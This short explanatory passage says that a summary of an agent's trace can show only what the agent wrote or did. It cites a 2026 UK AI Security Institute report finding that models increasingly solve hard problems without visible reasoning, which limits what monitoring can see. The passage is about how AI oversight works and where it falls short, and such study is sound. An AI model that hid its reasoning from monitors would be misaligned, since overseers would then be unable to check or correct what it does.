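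A summary of an agent's trace can include only what the agent wrote or did. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which limits what such a summary can show.
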